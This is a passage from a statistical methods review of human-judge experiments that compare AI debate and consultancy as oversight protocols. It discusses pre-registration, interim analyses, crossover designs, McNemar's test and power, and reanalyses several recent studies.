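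Pre-registration mattered in Recchia and colleagues' study because two planned analyses of the same outcome differed in statistical significance. The researchers measured how far judges moved toward the correct answer, in log-odds. Judges with the research questions moved less, by about 0.17 in the t-test (p = 0.09) and 0.16 in a mixed-effects model (p = 0.01). Because the researchers had named the t-test as the main analysis in advance, they reported no significant difference. Without that commitment, they could have presented the mixed-effects result as evidence that AI guidance harms human judgment.

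The t-test is also more trustworthy because the mixed-effects model had no random slopes for judges, which appears to have made its standard error too small (0.060, compared with about 0.094 for the t-test).

### Changing course and looking early

Recchia and colleagues had planned to recruit in two waves, but not to change the experiment between them. After the first wave, they decided the instructions and incentives were inadequate. Judges in the second wave received $15 for each correct answer and could stop researching once they felt more searching would not help.

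In the first wave, judges with the research questions did worse than those without them (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). In the second, they did slightly better (75% against 74%, p = 0.54). Either the new incentives or chance might explain this difference. The effects in the two waves differ by 3 to 4 points with a standard error of about 2.2, which is not significant either. Recchia and colleagues handled the change in incentives in the best way, by reporting the waves both separately and together. A pilot with the full instructions and payments might have made that change unnecessary.

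If the researchers had stopped after the first wave, they would have had a significant result showing harm. Stopping whenever the p-value drops below 0.05 raises the false positive rate. A researcher who tests once halfway through and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, has an 8.3% chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance is 14.2%.

Researchers can look early without this problem if they plan the looks, known as interim analyses, and use stricter thresholds. One common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and 0.048 at the end, which keeps the total false-positive rate at 5%. A rule of this type would require a p-value of about 0.012 for a look after 67 of 106 judges, so the first-wave result would not have justified stopping.

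Planned interim analyses can reduce the cost of human judgments. For detecting a rise from 74% to 84%, adding one O'Brien–Fleming interim analysis halfway through raises the maximum from 257 judgments per protocol to about 259. If the 10-point benefit is real, the study stops early about one time in five, and the average falls to about 232. A saving of about 10% is modest, but basic payments to judges in Study 2 came to about $90,000. Researchers can also plan to stop if early results make a useful benefit very unlikely.

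Checking data quality early doesn't raise the false-positive rate as long as nobody uses the answers to decide whether to continue. Liu and colleagues had pre-registered a release to 20 participants followed by the other 380, but they used four stages instead, which gave them more chances to catch faulty data.

### Do fixed plans suit exploratory research?

One could object that oversight research is too young for fixed plans. Researchers often don't know which questions are suitable, how to instruct judges or what kind of help to test, and a plan made too early may commit them to a bad experiment. Bowman and colleagues, for example, showed judges the correct answer after each question so that the judges could try strategies and learn which worked. The judges sent back pages of comments. No plan could have listed those strategies in advance, because the study was partly meant to discover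 them.

The objection is right about that stage of research, but Study 1 shows that the next stage can be different. Recchia and colleagues taught their judges the strategies that Bowman and colleagues had reported, then tested whether those judges could beat the model. They couldn't, at least on these questions and with a median of 7 minutes for each. The pre-registered test was useful because the exploratory study had already produced something specific to test.

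Pre-registration still allows unplanned analyses. Recchia and colleagues reported many and labeled them exploratory, so readers know to treat the benefit on the model's wrong answers as a hypothesis. Pre-registering only the last experiment in a series would also take little work. Khan and colleagues, for example, could have kept their seven earlier experiments flexible and registered the plan for the main one.

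A vague plan is a more serious problem than a rigid one. Liu and colleagues pre-registered that they would exclude people who failed "our comprehension check or our attention check", but described neither. In the finished study, people who failed the task-comprehension check could not continue. The researchers then excluded another 31 of 400 for failing questions about the story or reading faster than 400 words per minute. These rules are sensible, and the researchers disclosed the change, but the registered wording would have allowed many other rules. Reporting the main result with everyone included would show whether the choice of rules affected it.

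Registered reports are a stricter form of pre-registration. Researchers submit the introduction, methods and analysis plan to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This removes the incentive to find a significant result. It also lets reviewers criticize the design while researchers can still improve it. A reviewer of Study 1 could have asked how much power it had to compare the protocols, and the researchers could have recruited more judges or dropped the comparison.

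The main drawback of registered reports is delay. Reviewing a plan can take months, and AI models change quickly. Study 1 used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, and the conference paper appeared in 2026. The format best suits questions whose answers should outlast a particular model, such as whether people judge better after reading both sides. Much of this research appears at conferences such as AAAI and NeurIPS, which normally review finished papers, so most researchers in the field would have to publish elsewhere to use the format.

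### How often recent studies use either practice

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 that tested oversight protocols on people differ in their use of pre-registration and power analysis. Recchia and colleagues used both. Liu and colleagues pre-registered their study, but their main text gives no power calculation, only the sample size of 5 participants for each manipulated dialogue and 20 for each unmanipulated one. Carro and colleagues report a power analysis but no pre-registration in their main text. The design section of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes 68 judges and 896 sessions but mentions neither practice. Four papers are too few to show how common these practices are across the field.

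Liu and colleagues' study has the same kind of gap as Study 1. They pre-registered hypotheses about the combined effect of four rhetorical tricks and the effect of each trick alone, but far fewer judges saw each individual trick. The table compares the effects detectable in the two papers, using standard errors calculated from their published results.

| Comparison | Did a power analysis cover it? | Minimum detectable effect at 80% power | Measured effect (95% interval) |
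|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1: assisted judges against the model | Yes | 4 points | −4 (−7 to −1) |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1: with arguments against without | No | 8 points | +4 (−2 to +10) |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2: with research questions against without | Yes | 3 points | −1 (−3 to +1) |
| Liu and colleagues: all four tricks combined | None in main text | 8 points | +8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |
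| Liu and colleagues: anchoring alone | None in main text | 16 points | +9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |

The study could have detected anchoring reliably only if the true effect had been nearly twice the combined effect that Liu and colleagues measured. A table like this one in the pre-registration, with a row for every hypothesis, would have shown which questions the study was too small to answer.

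## Comparing protocols within the same judge

In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, each judge worked under only one protocol, so part of the difference between the groups came from who happened to be in them. Researchers can avoid this by comparing judges with themselves. In a crossover design, each judge works under every protocol, with different questions for each, so the protocols can be compared with each other. In a before-and-after design, each judge answers the same question before and after getting help. This compares one protocol with the judge's unaided answer, so on its own it can't show that debate is better than consultancy.

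### How much a crossover saves

Suppose each of J judges makes m judgments. If half the judges work only under debate and half only under consultancy, the variance of the measured difference is

4σ² × [1 + (m−1)ρ] / (Jm)

where the bracket is the design effect. In a crossover, each judge makes m/2 judgments under each protocol. If debate helps everyone equally, a judge's general skill cancels out, and only the variation within judges remains:

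4σ² × (1−ρ) / (Jm)

Dividing the first variance by the second gives the advantage of the crossover, [1 + (m−1)ρ]/(1−ρ).

| Judgments per judge | ρ = 0.025 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 1.51 | 2.05 | 3.22 |
| 50 | 2.28 | 3.63 | 6.56 |

With 20 judgments per judge and a ρ of 0.05, the crossover needs about half as many judges, so detecting a rise from 74% to 84% takes about 25 judges instead of 50.

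The saving is smaller if debate helps some judges more than others. If the benefit varies across judges with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the ratio falls from 2.05 to about 1.5. A crossover also saves few judgments compared with a study in which each judge makes only one. That study has no design effect and needs 514 judgments from 514 people, while the crossover needs about 490 from 25 people. Needing fewer people matters a lot if judges require hours of training, but much less if they can start after reading a page of instructions.

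### Practice and carry-over

Judges' accuracy can change as they work. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, it rose by about 4 points between a worker's first ten tasks and last ten. Suppose judges improve steadily by 4 points over a study, and all of them do consultancies in the first half and debates in the second. Debate would then look about 2 points better even if the protocols were equally good.

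Counterbalancing solves this problem by varying the order so that practice helps every protocol equally. Parrish and colleagues collected their data in three rounds, and workers saw all three conditions, one at a time, in a random, counterbalanced order. With a fixed order, a steady 4-point improvement would have separated the first condition from the last by almost 3 points, as much as the measured difference between snippets with and without arguments. Workers also had to get a new question each time, because they learned the right answer after each task.

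Counterbalancing doesn't remove carry-over, where experience with one protocol changes how judges perform under the other. For example, a judge who has watched debaters expose each other's omissions may question a lone consultant harder. Suppose this makes judges 6 percentage points more accurate in consultancies if they have already done debates, while their accuracy in debates doesn't depend on the order. If half the consultancies come after debates, average consultancy accuracy rises by 3 points, and debate's measured advantage shrinks by the same amount. In a drug trial, doctors can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second, but waiting between protocols wouldn't make judges unlearn what they have picked up.

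Researchers can check for carry-over by analyzing only the judgments each judge made under their first protocol. This discards half the judgments and turns the study into a between-judge comparison. For 25 judges with 20 judgments each, the standard error rises from about 3.5 points to about 6, so the check would detect only very large carry-over effects. If researchers expect strong carry-over, they are better off recruiting a separate group of judges for each protocol.

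### When a judge answers the same question twice

The usual analysis for a before-and-after design is McNemar's test, which looks only at judges who changed their answer. If b judges switch from wrong to right and c switch from right to wrong, accuracy among n judges changes by (b−c)/n. Judges who were right both times or wrong both times add nothing to this difference. If the help has no effect on accuracy, a switch is as likely to go one way as the other, so the test asks whether the split between b and c is more uneven than coin tosses would produce:

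χ² = (b−c)² / (b+c)

In McNemar's test, a χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 15 of 100 judges switch to the right answer and 5 switch away from it, accuracy rises by 10 points and χ² is 5 (p = 0.03). If 30 switch to the right answer and 20 away from it, accuracy also rises by 10 points, but χ² is only 2 (p = 0.16). Detecting a 10-point gain with 80% power takes about 194 judges if a quarter of them change their answer, and about 390 if half do.

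The test can show that accuracy changed, but not why. Judges who answer again after a few minutes have had more time to think, whatever they read in between. Stating an answer first may also make some people reluctant to change it.

### A crossover with a fixed order

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* combined the two designs. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. In each session, a judge decided whether a claim was true, spent three rounds questioning one or two AI advisers, and decided again. The data cover 448 debates and 448 consultancies about claims drawn from a set of 121.

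Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. The final gap of 10 points has a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points if all sessions are independent. Allowing for repeated judging by the same people widens the interval somewhat, but chance is still unlikely to explain the gap.

The order of the sessions is a bigger concern. All 68 judges did their consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had already practiced on an average of 6.6 consultancies. Both the selection and the practice would tend to favor debate. The paper's mixed-effects models include an effect for each judge, which helps with the selection. No model can correct for the order, because each judge's debates came after all of their consultancies.

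These problems probably don't explain the whole gap. If judges' true accuracies had a standard deviation of about 11 points (a ρ of 0.05), keeping the best three quarters would raise the average by less than 5 points, even if the researchers had identified them perfectly. Practice might add a few more points. Before getting help, judges were only 1.8 points more accurate in the debate sessions than in the consultancy ones. But first answers mostly reflect what judges already know about the claims, while the researchers selected judges for how well they handle arguments. The study makes it plausible that debate helps, but doesn't establish by how much. The conference version of the paper adds claims about climate change and gives a range of 4 to 10 points.

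Debate's advantage was 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs (p < 0.01) and 5 points for skeptical judges (p = 0.2). A direct test of whether the two groups differed gave p = 0.13, so it is unclear whether prior beliefs affect how much debate helps.

### One question per judge

Carro and colleagues had each of their 507 participants judge only one question under one protocol, to prevent one debate from influencing how a judge responded to the next. This rules out practice and carry-over between protocols, but it also means that debate and consultancy are compared across different people, and only the before-and-after comparison is within judges.

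Participants first chose between two opposing statements about a broad topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers used this answer to classify each participant's initial general belief as correct or incorrect, and tried to keep the two groups about equal. Participants then chose between two statements about a narrower matter, such as American policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s, and rated their confidence. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, they answered an attention check and then the narrow question again.

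In the debate group, 38 of 92 judges were right at first (41.3%) and 53 were right afterwards (57.6%). Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. An exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.003, and Carro and colleagues report p = 0.028 after correcting for their other tests. In the consultancy group, 41 of 80 were right at first (51.3%) and 39 were right afterwards (48.8%), with 16 switches to the right answer and 18 away from it (p = 1.0 after correction). Consultancy judges' average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 68% for debate judges.

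Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. Other data from the same study support the claim about debate. Two more groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% (127 judges) and from 50.5% to 54.3% (105 judges), though neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, which total 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 judges switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. This 10-point gain is smaller than the first group's 16-point gain, but the evidence for it is stronger because the sample is more than three times as large.

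The 16-point figure is probably too high because the 92 judges started at 41%, below the 50% that guessing would produce. If they had all answered again by tossing a coin, accuracy would have risen by almost 9 points without anyone learning anything. McNemar's test can't distinguish such a rise from learning, since it only tests whether accuracy changed.

Only a quarter of the actual judges changed their answer, so they were not all guessing again. If half had tossed a coin and the rest had kept their first answer, a quarter would also have changed, and accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. But the 23 changes would have split roughly 13 to 10 in favor of the correct answer, and a split at least as favorable as the observed 19 to 4 would happen only about 1.4% of the time. Random re-answering could explain some of the gain but is unlikely to explain all of it.

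### Did debate do better than consultancy?

As with interactions, a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ, so this question needs a direct comparison between them. That comparison can use judges' final answers, the change in each judge's answer, or final answers adjusted for first answers. The table gives all three comparisons, calculated from the published counts without correction for multiple tests.

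| Comparison | Debate's advantage | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 points | −6 to +24 | 0.24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | 12 points | −2 to +26 | 0.08 |
| Change from first to final answer | 19 points | +2 to +36 | 0.03 |

The estimates differ because the debate group began 10 points behind. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and the groups also differed in how many judges held correct general beliefs (48 of 80 in consultancy and 47 of 92 in debate). Comparing changes adds the whole 10 points to debate's advantage, which assumes the debate group would otherwise have stayed 10 points behind. But first answers were partly guesses and only loosely predicted final answers, so in these data a group that starts 10 points behind would be expected to finish about 4 points behind. The adjusted comparison adds only about 4 points,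 so it is the fairest of the three.

Subtracting the accuracy of first answers also adds noise here. If first and final accuracy vary about equally, subtracting makes the comparison more precise only when their correlation is above 0.5. Among these judges the correlation was below 0.4, so the standard error was larger for changes in accuracy (8.8 points) than for final accuracy (7.6 points).

Carro and colleagues planned suitable tests for comparing protocols, with Fisher's exact test for final answers and the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, for each judge's change. Their paper reports neither result for debate against consultancy with human judges. The Mann–Whitney test gives p ≈ 0.04 from the published counts. This somewhat supports their reading, but the correction they used for their other tests would probably raise the p-value above 0.05, and the same difference in starting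 points affects this test.

The two groups may also not have been comparable. The paper describes random assignment to questions, but not to protocols. Average pay also differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. If better pay made people read more carefully, some of debate's advantage came from the pay difference.

The switches in the two studies show where debate's advantage came from.

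| Study and protocol | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

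Debate did not correct mistaken judges more often than consultancy did in either study. Its advantage came from judges who started out right and stayed right. This makes sense, because a consultant arguing for the right answer can correct a mistaken judge without an opponent. An opponent matters mainly when the consultant argues for the wrong answer. This way of splitting Carro and colleagues' judges was chosen after the results were known, so it is weak evidence on its own. But in the larger study, debate judges abandoned right answers significantly less often than consultancy judges, whether their initial confidence was low, moderate or high.

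Another 89 of Carro and colleagues' participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same broad topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for judges who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. However, the interval around the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and the 89 judges' accuracy was not significantly above chance, so the data are also compatible with no benefit carrying over.

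### What the power analysis covered

Carro and colleagues calculated their sample size for the interaction between protocol and prior belief, which they considered the hardest effect in the study to detect. They assumed a "medium" effect, with a Cohen's f (the spread of group averages relative to the variation within groups) of 0.25. For 80% power, they needed 200 participants, or 20 for each of the ten combinations of five protocols and two beliefs.

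The assumed effect, an f of 0.25, is large, although basing the sample size on an interaction looks cautious because interactions usually need larger samples than simple differences. When about half of all answers are right, the standard deviation of a single answer is 50 percentage points. The accuracy gap between people with correct and incorrect beliefs would then typically have to differ from its average by 25 points under a given protocol. For a comparison of just two protocols, the same f corresponds to a 25-point difference in accuracy between them.

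With 200 participants, debate and consultancy would have had 40 judges each, and the study would have had about a 14% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points in final accuracy. The researchers collected far more data than their plan required, but with groups of 92 and 80 judges, the chance of detecting that difference is still only about 26%. The minimum detectable effect is about 21 points. Detecting the 9-point difference they measured would take about 490 judges per protocol.

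The consultancy group has only 80 judges, which limits how much precision the comparison gains from using all 324 debate judges. With all of them included, debate's advantage in final accuracy is 10 points, with an interval of −2 to +22 (p = 0.11). Additional participants would have been more useful in the consultancy condition than in another version of debate.

A crossover could have tested the difference with far fewer people. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 770 people if each makes one judgment. Carro and colleagues' questions cover ten unrelated topics, so each judge could have answered one question per topic, five under debate and five under consultancy, in a counterbalanced order. With a ρ of 0.05, this design would need about 73 judges, or about 80 if the benefit varied by 10 points from judge to judge. A debate on one topic would give judges no information about another,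 so the main remaining risk would be that judges learn from the debates how to question a consultant.
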